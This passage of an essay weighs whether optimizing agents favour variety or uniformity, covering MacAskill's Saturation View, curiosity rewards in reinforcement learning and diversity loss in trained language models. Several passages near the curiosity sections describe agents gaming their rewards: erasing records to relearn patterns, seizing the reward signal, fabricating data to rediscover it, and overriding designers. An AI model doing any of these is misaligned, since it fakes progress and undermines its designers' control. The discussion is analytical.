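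Bostrom then asks when one mind becomes two. He imagines a computer that runs a conscious mind, and splits each of its wires lengthwise. At first the current runs in both halves, and if something blocked one half, its current would flow through the other. Once insulation prevents this, the halves can compute separately, and Bostrom thinks the second experience begins at that point. If the insulation covers only part of the circuit or is unreliable, he thinks there can be a fractional number of identical experiences. This creates a difficulty for his hedonium example, in which the AI saves resources by letting many minds share most of their machinery. If they share too much, there may be fewer minds than the AI estimates.

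Unification still has some appeal. A commenter on *The Reified Referent*, a forum post that criticises MacAskill's draft, argues that no mind can tell from the inside which copy it is or how many copies there are. It is hard to say who benefits from adding another copy.

But Unification would lead to very little variety. In replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill points out that under Unification an exact copy of an experience adds no value, while a copy with a background object in a slightly different shade adds full value. If thirty background details can each take two shades, there are more than a billion distinct versions of the same experience. A hedonist who accepted Unification would produce the same experience over and over with trivial changes, much like Yudkowsky's aliens with their pixel colours. MacAskill considered basing his own theory on Unification, but he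 wanted to avoid this kind of future.

### How uniformity wins

MacAskill's derivation compares two worlds of the same size. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives that differ enormously from one another, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. He thinks Variety is better, but two widely accepted principles together imply that Homogeneity is.

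Under Pareto, if the same people exist in two worlds, and some are better off in the first and nobody is worse off, the first world is better. Under Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare. A small version of Variety might contain a painter whose life is worth 98, a mathematician at 99 and a sailor at 100.

1. Raise the painter and the mathematician to 100, and leave all three lives as different as before. By Pareto, the new world is better than the original.
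2. Replace the painter and the mathematician with two more copies of the sailor. There are still three people at 100, so by Anonymity the world is exactly as good as it was after the first step.
3. The three sailors are therefore better than the original three people.

The same steps work for a trillion people, and for a best life that is very slightly better than the others. The problem comes from the step that replaces the painter and the mathematician. Anonymity implies that it doesn't matter whether the painter and the sailor are different people, although it sounds like a rule of fairness, since it shouldn't matter which of them has the better life.

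Most theories of population ethics satisfy both principles, so they give the same ranking in this case even when they differ on nearly everything else. A total utilitarian compares 300 with 297, and an average utilitarian compares 100 with 99. A critical-level theorist counts only welfare above some threshold, and with a threshold of 50 compares 150 with 147. Forethought's summary of *The Saturation View* points out that even egalitarians should prefer the three sailors, who are perfectly equal.

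MacAskill calls the practical result the Monoculture Recommendation. For a fixed stock of resources, some population made entirely of exact copies of a small number of beings is at least as good as any other. So far nobody has been able to follow this advice, and governments that enforced uniformity have tended to make people worse off. But with digital minds, a future civilisation could search for the design that gets the most welfare from its resources and run as many copies as those resources allowed.

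### Reasons to value variety

MacAskill imagines a moment of love or insight far better than anything humanity has yet experienced. It never happens, because another moment is slightly better for the same resources and the universe contains endless repeats of that one instead. He feels this as a tremendous loss. Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz similarly suggested that God would want to create many kinds of good life, not only the best kind.

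Many of MacAskill's readers felt no such loss, or felt it but didn't trust the feeling. New experiences usually teach people something, and repeated ones usually get worse, so a liking for variety could be a useful habit that misleads us when variety has no benefits. It could also be a hedge, because someone unsure which experiences are good does well to try several. MacAskill accepts that both explanations have some force but still prefers Variety. Someone who was only hedging would happily switch to the single best experience once they were certain which it was, like the hedonium maker that learns which process produces pleasure.

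MacAskill asks people who don't share his intuition to imagine living for an extremely long time. They could have a wide range of wonderful experiences, or repeat the single best moment again and again without getting bored. He thinks most people would want the range. Some utilitarians think we should judge a world by imagining living through every life in it. Anyone who does this and wants variety within their own life should also want variety between lives.

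Not everyone would choose a range of experiences. One critic imagines being offered two experiences, one amazing and the other slightly less so, with no memory of having had either before, and would take the amazing one. Someone who chose this way every time would relive the same moment over and over, as in Yudkowsky's example, but none of their choices would seem foolish when they made it.

Whether repetition adds value may depend on the kind of good being repeated. *Population ethics and the value of variety*, an earlier forum post, tests this with cases of amnesia. Eating the same ice cream twice, and forgetting the first time, seems about twice as good as eating it once. It is less clear that seeing a great film twice in this way is twice as good. A musician who wrote a song, forgot it and then wrote the same song again would seem to have lost something important. On this account, a person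 could value variety in art and discovery but see no need for it in simple pleasures such as hedonium.

MacAskill similarly suggests that Michelangelo's *David* is more valuable than any replica of it, and that the first journey to the South Pole is a greater achievement than the thousandth. If being first matters for statues and expeditions, it might also matter for lives. But one sceptic can't see any value in a polar bear taking a route no polar bear has taken before if it makes no difference to the bear's welfare. The expedition might be a special case because the first explorers needed more courage and skill, which people admire.

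In *Valuing Diversity*, Livermore (2024) tries to separate the value of variety from its side effects. He imagines a society planning to send out vessels that will each support about a million people in orbit around a distant star. It can start every colony from the same million embryos or give each a different founding population, which is harder and so means fewer colonies. Different populations would reduce the risk of losing every colony, since some might survive a danger that killed others, but Livermore stipulates that the identical plan is expected to yield more colonies even after allowing for risk. He also stipulates that the colonists don't mind having near-copies elsewhere. Total welfare is then higher with identical colonies, but he still sees a reason to prefer different ones, because they would contain a greater range of experience.

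Livermore treats variety as one consideration alongside the amount of welfare and how fairly it is distributed, so enough extra colonies could make up for the sameness. This seems the most plausible form of the claim that variety matters, but it leaves open how much welfare is worth giving up for variety.

### Whether anyone benefits from variety

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that Variety is better for nobody. Changing the three sailors back into the original three people would lower two lives from 100 to 98 and 99 and benefit no one. The two people made worse off would have no reason to care that the world was now more varied.

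MacAskill replies that the value lies in the pattern of the whole world, and that Thornley's standard would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or nature beyond their contribution to someone's welfare. He compares this to a single life, in which a person who chooses variety over endless repeats of the best moment gets less than the best on some days. The person's self on one of those days could complain too, but the complaint would miss what makes the whole life good.

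An important difference between the cases is that the person on Tuesday remembers Monday and looks forward to Wednesday, so one person has the varied life, whereas nobody lives both the painter's life and the sailor's. MacAskill answers that the boundaries between people may not matter much morally, and that in some sense everyone may be living one life. Readers who accept this have a good reply to Thornley, but others will have to treat variety as a value independent of anyone's interests and accept that some people should sometimes be slightly worse off for its sake.

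*The Reified Referent* supports the objection with an example of two people in sealed rooms who will never meet or hear of each other. In one world, the first gets a foot massage and the second a wonderful meal. In the other, both get the meal. The massage and the meals are all equally good. On MacAskill's theory, the world with the massage is better, although neither person would be better or worse off in the other world. The post concludes that this preference belongs to an imaginary onlooker who sees both rooms and likes variety.

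But nobody in either room experiences the two rooms' total welfare, so a utilitarian who adds it up seems to need the same onlooker. The post calls this reply puzzling, but answers that variety, unlike total welfare, can change without anything changing for anyone. This is a real difference, and people who think ethics is entirely about what happens to individuals will probably find it decisive.

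A comment on the earlier forum post imagines someone who can save either eleven identical people or ten who differ from one another. The eleven would argue that there is one more of them, and it is hard to imagine telling them that they count for less because they are alike. Another commenter thought that identical people might themselves prefer to save someone different. Nobody has met an exact copy of a person, so people's intuitions about such copies are untrained, and it isn't clear how much weight those intuitions deserve.

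### The Saturation View

MacAskill's theory places every possible kind of experience in a space, which he calls a landscape. Each point is a type, such as a particular kind of awe or affection, and similar types are close together. How good the experience is does not form part of its type. An experience adds its welfare to its own point and, to a lesser extent, to the points around it, up to a limited distance. The welfare that reaches a point is the intensity there. A saturation function, φ, turns intensity into value, and it rises more and more slowly towards a ceiling of 1. The value of a world is then

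V = ∫ C(s) · φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) · φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s).

Here I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the intensities of good and bad experiences at point s, C(s) is the most value that point can contribute, and μ measures the size of regions. MacAskill compares the landscape to a colour wheel with a small lamp over each point. Every good experience sends some current to the lamps near it, and the aim is to light up as much of the wheel as possible. This is diminishing returns per kind, except that near-copies count partly as the same kind and each region has an upper limit.

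He illustrates the theory with a wheel reduced to a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells are types of experience that are clearly good or clearly bad, and the centre cell is for experiences with welfare close to zero. An experience in an outer cell spreads its welfare evenly over that cell and all its neighbours, including diagonal ones. The welfare of an experience in the centre cell stays in that cell. The saturation function is φ(x) = x/(x + 1).

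Suppose there are two red experiences worth 3 and 5, a purple one worth 6, and a turquoise one worth −4. Red is in a corner, so its total of 8 spreads over four cells, 2 to each. Purple is on the edge beside it, so its 6 spreads over six cells, 1 to each. Turquoise is in another corner and adds 1 unit of negative intensity to each of four cells.

| Cells | Intensity in each | Value of each | Total |
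|---|---|---|---|
| Four that red and purple both reach | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Two that only purple reaches | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Four that turquoise reaches | 1 (negative) | −0.5 | −2 |

The world is worth 3 + 1 − 2 = 2.

A monoculture on this grid can light at most six cells, so its value stays below 6 however many copies it contains, while a varied world can approach 9. Spreading just 24 units of welfare evenly over the eight outer types makes a world worth about 6.4, more than any amount of welfare of a single type. Variety makes little difference when total welfare is low. With 2.4 units, the even spread is worth about 1.85 and the best single type about 1.71.

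In the full theory, the landscape would need at least trillions of trillions of cells, and each experience would light only a tiny part of it. MacAskill also suggests that value should rise almost in proportion to intensity until a region holds an enormous number of near-copies. The second copy of a blissful experience would then be worth almost as much as the first, which is incompatible with Unification. These choices make the theory close to total utilitarianism in ordinary cases. One reader, who has an identical twin with a very similar life, asked whether he had less moral worth than other people, but with these settings the difference would be negligible.

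MacAskill prefers to apply the theory to experiences rather than whole lives. Otherwise it would favour helping people with unusual lives over people with common ones, even when the second group was worse off. A reader named Vitalik raised a related worry that if a billion people have similar, moderately good lives, the theory might imply that any extra resources should go to one tycoon, because nobody has been a tycoon yet. MacAskill accepts that this can happen, but only if the money makes the tycoon's life different in kind, since making someone richer or happier doesn't add variety by itself.

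The theory also blocks the argument about oysters, whose experiences all belong in the centre cell. On the grid, 10¹⁰⁰ lives at a welfare of 0.001 can never be worth more than 1, while a large and varied population of excellent lives can be worth nearly 9. Critics reply that MacAskill has just assumed that barely good experiences occupy a small part of the landscape. He partly agrees, because he allows people to shape the landscape to fit their moral judgements. His independent argument is that some kinds of experience, such as creative insight, don't come in barely good versions. But a life of great joys and nearly equal miseries can be both varied and barely worth living, and he accepts that enough of these lives could be better than a smaller number of excellent ones.

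*Eigenism* (2026) reaches a similar limit by discounting people who are redundant to a community. If M barely happy strangers join a community of N people, the value they add depends on the fraction M/(N + M), which never exceeds 1. For a community of 1,000, the fraction is 50 per cent with 1,000 newcomers and 99 per cent with 99,000, so another billion would add almost nothing.

MacAskill counts such results as a further argument for variety. His theory also avoids fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of something good enough is better than a guarantee of something excellent, because it puts a ceiling on total value. If a guaranteed future has half the maximum value, no gamble with less than a 50 per cent chance of success can beat it, assuming that failure is worth nothing. Avoiding fanaticism is a good reason to like the theory but a weaker reason to value variety, because any theory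 with a ceiling avoids it too.

A mind that followed the Saturation View wouldn't be a tiling agent in the usual sense, but it wouldn't want endless novelty either. The formula ignores the order in which things happen and whether anyone is surprised. Once the mind had found the good regions of the landscape, it would fill each of them with huge numbers of near-copies and have no further reason to explore. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* makes a related complaint, arguing that variety creates value through discovery, as people work out in their own lives what is worth caring about, and that MacAskill instead treats experience as a map to be measured and scored. How to draw that map, or decide how far apart two experiences are, remains largely open.

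### Suffering and worlds that are already full

If adding similar good experiences eventually stops adding much value, adding similar suffering may eventually stop making things much worse. MacAskill imagines a Diverse Hell, where everyone suffers a different torture, and a Uniform Hell, where everyone suffers the worst of those tortures. He leans weakly towards thinking the Diverse Hell is worse, but many of his readers disagreed. The theory can accommodate their view by treating all suffering as a single type.

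That doesn't remove what he calls the problem of cheap suffering. On the grid, the first experience worth −4 in a corner lowers the value of the world by 2, the second by only 0.67, and the third by 0.33. By the 63rd, the loss is smaller than the value of one experience worth 0.001 in an empty centre cell. Adding that person's suffering together with one barely noticeable pleasure would therefore improve the world. In the full theory, this would still happen, but only after astronomical amounts of similar suffering.

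MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view. He could let suffering add up without limit, but fanaticism would then return. On that view, a guaranteed billion galaxies of suffering could be better than near-certain bliss on a vast scale with a tiny chance of enough barely bad lives. He also argues that any theory that combines a limit on how bad things can get with maximizing expected value will have some version of the problem. That may be true, but a total utilitarian can treat it as a reason to reject the limit.

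Bostrom's point about infinity is a problem here too. If the universe is infinite and varied enough, every kind of experience has already occurred infinitely many times. Every region is then at maximum intensity, and nothing anyone does can add to it. MacAskill grants that our universe may well be like this. He leans towards measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include positive numbers smaller than any ordinary fraction. Another good life would then add an infinitesimal amount of value, enough to break a tie.

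This lets the theory guide action, because anyone with some doubt about whether the universe is already full could act as if it weren't. Even a small chance of an ordinary gain outweighs an infinitesimal one. But if the universe is full, ending a famine adds less than a trillionth of the value that a good meal would add to an empty one. Total utilitarians also have serious problems with infinity, but they can say that the famine matters as much as it would anywhere else.

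MacAskill and Tarsney plan a joint academic paper that will take the comments into account. It does not seem to have appeared as of early December 2026.

### Copying whole societies

Some readers think MacAskill doesn't need a new theory, because the three sailors would not be as well off as he supposes. If relationships are part of a good life, and friendship with a copy of oneself is worth less than friendship with someone different, a world of copies would be worse for the people in it. If each copy falsely believed that it had a variety of friends, its life would be a kind of deception. Either way, someone who cares only about welfare would already have a reason to make people different from one another.

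This is a good objection to tiling with single minds, and it doesn't require anyone to sacrifice their welfare for a pattern. But, as with the replayed moment, it only implies that the best pattern is larger than one mind, because an agent could copy a whole community instead. The reader who suggested this thought many copies of an improved Earth would not obviously be worse than many different worlds.

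Livermore's colonies are close to a test of that. Each has a million people with real friends, families and projects, and no one in them minds that the others exist. Anyone who still wants the colonies to differ must value variety apart from what relationships add. Others may have been objecting only to thin and lonely lives, and would not object to an agent that repeated a rich society forever.

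Free choice wouldn't necessarily prevent such a future. MacAskill points out that many beings who each wanted the best life for themselves might all choose the same one. If they also valued variety, they would face a collective action problem, as people do with clean air. Each would have to accept a slightly worse life to make the world more varied, but one life would make almost no difference to the whole. They could agree to live in different ways, but without such an agreement they might end up in a monoculture that none of them wanted.

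## What happens when novelty itself is the goal

Each tiling agent described so far either uses novelty as a means to something else or doesn't use it at all. A designer who wanted to prevent tiling could reward an agent for discovery itself. The agent would then have no reason to replay its best moment, since a replay reveals nothing new. But the designer would first have to define discovery as a score a machine can calculate, and several obvious scores lead to new kinds of monotony.

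### Paying an agent to compress what it sees

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes a score based on data compression. His agent records everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode the record. Any regularity helps. Newton's law of gravity takes only a few symbols to write down, but someone who knows it needs far fewer bits to describe how a great many apples fell. When the agent finds a better compressor, its reward is the number of bits saved:

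r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h).

Here h is the history of observations so far, and C(p, h) is the number of bits that compressor p needs to reproduce h, including the bits for p's own rules. Both compressors have to encode the same history, because otherwise the agent would lose reward just for having seen more.

Suppose a lamp flashes once a second and keeps repeating the sequence dim, dim, bright, dim, bright. After 1,000 flashes, the agent has 1,000 bits of raw data and starts looking for patterns. Assume any rule takes ten bits to state and replaces the previous one.

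| What the agent has noticed | Bits needed for the history | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000 | – |
| 60 per cent of the flashes are dim | 981 | 19 |
| Two bright flashes never come in a row | 561 | 420 |
| The same five flashes repeat | 10 | 551 |
| Nothing further | 10 | 0 |

Knowing the percentage of dim flashes saves few bits, because it only lets the agent use slightly shorter codes for them. Once the agent knows that a dim flash always follows a bright one, it needs no bits for 400 of the flashes. When it knows the whole pattern, the reward falls to zero and stays there, since the agent can already predict every later flash. A lamp that was always dim would give the agent all its reward at once and then none. If a coin toss decided each flash, the agent would have no regularity to find and would get no reward. Schmidhuber's own examples are always staying in the dark and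 watching a screen of white noise, and he calls both boring.

He separates beauty, which depends on how short the agent's description of a thing is, from interest, which depends on how fast that description is shrinking. A song can therefore stay beautiful after it has stopped being interesting. Enjoyment also depends on what the listener knows. Twelve-tone music may sound like noise to most people, but those who have studied its principles tend to enjoy it more.

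Schmidhuber thinks the same drive explains science, art and jokes. A physicist designs experiments in search of a law that shortens the description of the results. An artist combines familiar things so that the whole takes fewer bits to describe than the parts separately. The main difference, in his view, is that scientists state the regularity formally, while someone looking at a painting may only feel it. He also reports grinning in the mirror whenever he improved at juggling. These examples are suggestive, but he admits that the evidence for the theory in humans is largely anecdotal and proposes experiments to test it. He also leaves out much of what people get from art, such as being reminded of a first kiss by a song.

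The formula is a good answer to tiling. The rewards from the lamp add up to 990 bits, and no finite record can yield more reward than its original length, so the agent has to keep finding new things to understand. But if the agent could erase both its record and its compressor, it could learn the lamp's pattern again for another 990 bits, and do this forever. Schmidhuber tells designers to keep all data permanently, which would prevent this as long as the agent couldn't override the designers.

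### Whether Schmidhuber thinks curiosity is convergent

Schmidhuber writes that "every intelligent system interested in achieving future goals should be motivated to compress" its observations, because a better explanation of the past helps it plan. This is a claim of convergence, but only about curiosity as a means to other goals, so it applies to a paperclip maximizer as much as to a poet.

He also recommends giving machines curiosity as a separate reward. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power wouldn't need this, because it would discover where curiosity was helpful. Real machines have limited computing power and may go a long time without outside reward, so he thinks designers should build curiosity in to save the machines the work of discovering its uses. He explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

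He argues that curiosity is useful, not that every intelligent agent will want it for its own sake. Still, if designers follow his advice, machines will come to value novelty for its own sake in much the way humans did. This gives some support to the claim that most capable agents will value novelty this way, but not that all of them must.

### The noisy television

Measuring compression progress takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to test each new compressor on its whole history. Rewarding prediction error takes less. The agent predicts what it will see next and gets more reward the more wrong it is. This draws it towards things it doesn't yet understand, and the reward normally fades as its predictions improve. Schmidhuber's first curious systems, in 1990, worked this way, but by 1991 he had pointed out that noise would keep producing errors, and therefore reward, forever.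 Interest in prediction error nevertheless revived in 2017, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021).

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested novelty-seeking agents in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. In the main experiments, the agents were rewarded only for prediction error, not for the game score. One version still scored more than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games, and an agent playing Super Mario Bros. discovered 11 levels. The agents also learned to avoid dying, since death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. The paper suggests that curiosity aligned with high scores because game designers lead players towards new things.

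Burda and colleagues then built a version of a well-known thought experiment. They put a television in a virtual maze with nine rooms and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent got rewards for prediction error and for reaching the far room. Agents typically learned to reach the goal every time when there was no television, but they learned drastically more slowly with one, though some eventually succeeded if the experiment ran for long enough. Even an agent that understood the television perfectly would have kept getting reward from it, because the next channel was random and so couldn't be predicted.

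An agent watching television has one new experience after another by its own measure of novelty, although anyone else would see it doing the same thing the whole time.

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues replaced predicting the next observation with the easier task of predicting how a fixed network with randomly chosen settings would respond to what the agent was seeing. This agent beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge, a notoriously difficult Atari game. But noise can trap this kind of agent too, depending on the fixed network's input.

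In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) compared several rewards on a grid of 900 squares. Each square in one half shows a fixed image of 200 black or white pixels, while each square in the other half shows a new random image on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well each agent could predict the fixed images.

| What the agent's reward depends on | Average final error |
|---|---|
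| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| How rarely it has visited a square | 5.59 |
| Improvement after one training step | 2.94 |
| No reward, moves at random | 2.35 |
| Prediction error minus the part it can't learn away | 1.86 |

Guessing that every pixel was halfway between black and white would give an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for prediction error had learned essentially nothing. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement instead in 1991, but improvement over a single step is so noisy that this agent did worse than one moving at random. The best agent used a second network, called a critic, to estimate how much error would remain no matter how long it trained, and counted only the error above that level. It spent 71 per cent of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43 per cent for the random agent. The grid has no obstacles, which makes random wandering unusually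 effective, and Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tried their method in anything larger.

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) also reward improvement and smooth out the measurement with a second network, which estimates the error the agent would have made before its latest update. They tested the agent on a simulated car in a valley, with an extra control that fills the car's sensors with noise. Adding this control reduced the share of possible situations their agent visited from 76.5 to 67.0 per cent, a relative drop of 12.4 per cent. Six rival methods dropped by between 33 and 86 per cent. But without the noise, four of the six had explored more than Hou and colleagues' agent, with the best covering 91 per cent. Resistance to noise may therefore reduce exploration in worlds that contain little of it.

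### Knowledge-seeking agents

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau, one of the two researchers who devised the delusion box, describes a theoretical agent that needs no teacher and whose only goal is to explore its world completely. Early versions sought observations to which they assigned a low probability. This works if the world contains no chance, but *AIXIjs* (2017) points out that a sufficiently rich source of noise would trap them.

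Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, changed the goal to information gain, which is how far an observation moves the agent's beliefs about which world it is in. If P(w) is the probability the agent gave to world w beforehand and Q(w) the probability it gives afterwards, the gain is

Σ Q(w) · log₂(Q(w)/P(w)).

Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that a closed door hides a staircase or a brick wall. Opening the door raises the probability of whichever is there from 1/2 to 1, for an information gain of log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The result of a fair coin toss is just as hard to predict, but it doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the door or anything else, so the gain is zero. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls agents that want unpredictable observations entropy-seeking and those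 that want information gain information-seeking. After opening the door, an entropy-seeking agent would toss the coin forever, while an information-seeking agent would look for another door.

Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take, and that it avoids traps it could never escape. It also has little reason to use a delusion box, because inputs it programmed itself contain no information about the world. No real computer could run the full version, which considers every computable world.

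Even this agent might run out of things to want. If it starts out considering a million worlds equally likely, it can expect to gain at most about 20 bits of information (log₂ of a million is 19.9). Once it knows which world it is in, every action scores zero, and it has no preference between traveling further and standing still. With infinitely many possible worlds, it might never find out which one it is in.

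### When two things count as the same

Things that are new, learnable and trivial are harder to deal with than noise, which hardly anyone finds interesting. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a reward that could trap an agent forever in front of a television showing an endless series of new images, though not in front of one flipping between a few preset images. In *OMNI* (2023), Zhang, Lehman and colleagues worry about an agent that spends all its time rearranging silverware into slightly different layouts.

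Any measure of novelty needs a rule for when two things are the same. If the rule is very fine, a video game with one pixel recoloured counts as a new game, and an agent could keep recolouring pixels for the lifetime of the stars without repeating itself. A very coarse rule could treat all human lives as the same, so that no life after the first would be new. In his essay on boredom, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who would look at one day in the life of one human and have no interest in seeing any others. Their own civilisation would seem needlessly chaotic to us, because nobody in it would play a game for long enough to get good at it. The Saturation View faces the same difficulty because it needs a measure of how different two experiences are.

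Counting what the agent has already seen doesn't avoid the problem. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) points out that if there are more possible things than the agent can ever meet, the count depends entirely on how someone groups them. If the agent can meet them all, it ends up visiting each equally often and stops learning.

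Rewarding compression seems to work better, because the compressor itself groups similar things together. Once an agent knows that lamps repeat patterns of five flashes, it can encode a second lamp with a different pattern in a few bits from the start, so it gets almost no reward for it. But an agent that had to learn each lamp from scratch could collect nearly the full reward from one lamp after another. There are only 32 patterns of five flashes, but more than a million of twenty. What counts as new therefore depends on how well the agent generalises, and a less capable agent may keep finding novelty in what a more capable one treats as repetition.

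A curious agent also has to guess which subjects it can still learn from before it spends effort on them. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that, under their assumptions, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. The agent therefore has a good reason to drop a subject that has stopped producing results, roughly as people do when they get bored.

Zhang and colleagues borrow the rule for sameness from humans instead. They mixed 15 worthwhile tasks in a simplified version of Minecraft with 90 dull variations, such as collecting three pieces of wood and then four, and 1,023 tasks that were far too hard. A language model judged which tasks people would find interesting, and the system became a thousand times less likely to practise the ones the model judged boring. This worked better than choosing tasks by learning progress alone. Herrmann and Schmidhuber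 object that what teaches a human something may not teach a machine anything, since the two learn differently and know different things. The method also doesn't support the claim that capable minds converge on novelty, because the machine's idea of what is interesting comes from human writing.

### Novelty in the middle range

Yudkowsky proposes seeking novelty in a middle range, between activities as basic as breathing and ones as general as thinking. His essay on boredom also places lasting commitments, such as caring about sentient minds or revising beliefs in response to evidence, at the general end. A person who got bored with evidence and started believing whatever an internet forum said would not be better off. Within the middle range, he counts an activity as novel if the agent can learn something from it that its earlier insights don't already cover.

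Yudkowsky illustrates the need for an upper limit with a conscious chess program. Every game feels different to it until it gains access to its own code and sees the same routine evaluating position after position. He admits to a small, unreasonable fear that understanding intelligence would spoil everything for him in this way. He suggests that a mind able to edit itself could choose not to apply boredom at that level.

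The definition in terms of insight comes from Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Complex Novelty* (2008), which responds to a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer, an uploaded human, has altered himself to find carving table legs completely absorbing, and has made 162,329 of them. Yudkowsky might carve one if he could learn something from it. He compares this with solving a first Rubik's Cube, which leads a person to discover general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. The same ideas apply to a larger cube, so the person learns less from solving it. Yudkowsky writes that learning is therefore fun but also reduces the amount of fun left to have.

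This is close to compression progress and has a similar awkward consequence, since a cleverer mind exhausts each puzzle sooner. Yudkowsky jokes that Peer should make himself stupid enough for every table leg to be a fresh challenge. His serious answer is that greater intelligence also lets a mind reach new problems. A chimpanzee can't get bored with the deeper ideas in a Rubik's Cube because it never reaches them. He thinks the supply of worthwhile problems grows much faster than any mind could use it up, though he calls the argument inconclusive. One reader doubted that inventing and solving another arbitrary mathematical problem would be any better than carving another table leg.

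Another reader asked whether this was a human value or just Yudkowsky's, since many people seem content to succeed in the same way year after year. Yudkowsky replied that their lives look repetitive only from a distance, and that they don't watch the same film every time they go to the cinema. But some people do watch the same film many times, and one fan said he noticed something new on each viewing. If noticing something new is enough, the definition allows far more repetition than it seemed to. The proposal is clear about table legs and recoloured pixels, but reasonable people would disagree about many cases in between.

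### Feeling discovery and making discoveries

An agent could have an excellent rule for deciding whether two things are the same and still not pursue real novelty, if its goal were the feeling of discovery. *Value is Fragile* (Read the Sequences) describes such a mind, which constantly feels that it is discovering something but never does. Peer, in Greg Egan's *Permutation City*, is a milder case, because he really does carve table legs, but he has chosen to be fascinated by them.

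Curious machines can fail in the same way if they can take control of their reward signal. Even an agent that could get reward only by compressing data could make up the data. It could fill a record with hidden patterns, forget how it had made them, and then find them again. Schmidhuber's formula rewards these discoveries just as it rewards the discovery of a law of physics. He welcomes this in artists, who create regularities for themselves and others to find, but the formula alone doesn't distinguish an artist from a machine that keeps rediscovering patterns it hid from itself.

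The formula also doesn't require anyone to enjoy the discoveries. Schmidhuber suggests that a good compressor would form an internal symbol for the agent itself, since the agent is involved in everything it observes, and that one could call the agent conscious whenever that symbol was active. This is a modest sense of "conscious", and an agent could meet it and still be the kind of explorer Yudkowsky feared, making real discoveries that nobody enjoys.

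### Someone has to choose it

Burda and colleagues trained agents without any outside reward, and those agents show that a machine can value a crude form of novelty for its own sake. Their designers gave them that value, as with every other curious machine described here. Intelligence alone wouldn't supply it, since a titanium-cube maximizer could understand all of this research and still choose not to become curious.

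Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that today's language-model agents are not curious in this sense, even when they do research. A curious agent would have to make predictions about its surroundings, improve them, choose actions because of what it expected to learn, and retain what it learned. Current agents, they say, vary their attempts by random sampling instead. They allow that something like curiosity could occur inside a network, though nobody has yet demonstrated it. If they are right, machines can become very capable without acquiring this goal.

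Herrmann and Schmidhuber speculate that general intelligences, human and artificial, might eventually share a notion of what is interesting, but a mind can recognise what is interesting without wanting it.

When Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, he said it would try to build a "maximally curious" AI. This is an attempt to give an AI curiosity as a goal instead of waiting for intelligence to produce it. An agent with that goal might want as much of the universe as a tiling agent does. According to *Artificial Agency Program* (2026), an agent whose learning is limited by its senses, memory or computing power should prefer to expand whichever limits it most, as long as this doesn't take too many resources.

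## Whether optimization makes today's AI systems more repetitive

Tiling agents are hypothetical, but companies already train language models to produce the answers that score highest with human raters or automatic checks. Researchers can test whether this optimization narrows a model's behaviour by comparing how much its answers vary before and after training. They can't infer from this what a future agent would want, because a model may give repetitive or varied answers without preferring either.

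### Why training for reward narrows a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that earn high rewards. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that the training aims to maximize

Σ π(y) · r(y) − b · Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

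Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, π₀(y) is its original probability, π(y) is its new probability, and b is the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so r(y) − b · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. The best π(y) is therefore proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/b),

as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) also proves. The penalty works much like diminishing returns per kind, because each further bit of probability given to one answer costs more than the last.

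Suppose there are only two answers, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. The table shows how often the trained model would give the better one.

| Strength of penalty, b | Better answer starts at 50% | Better answer starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 23.2% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 99.96% |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% |

With a strong penalty, the model mostly keeps its earlier behavior, including its flaws. With a weak penalty, a small difference in reward almost entirely determines which answer it gives. The penalty keeps every answer's probability above zero, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from this that it prevents collapse. But when b is 0.01, a user would see the second answer only about once in 22,000 tries. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that collapse can still happen if the penalty is weak, and that many studies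 have found less varied output after training on human preferences, even with the penalty. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that a stronger penalty preserves some diversity but lowers accuracy on the training tasks.

If two answers earn exactly the same reward, the formula keeps them in their original proportions. Without a penalty, maximizing reward gives no reason to prefer either answer, just as an agent with two equally good patterns has no reason to drop one. But training can still drop one. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting with several equally good answers, two standard training methods eventually give all the probability to a single answer. The model gives one answer slightly more often by chance, so training reinforces that answer more often and its lead grows.

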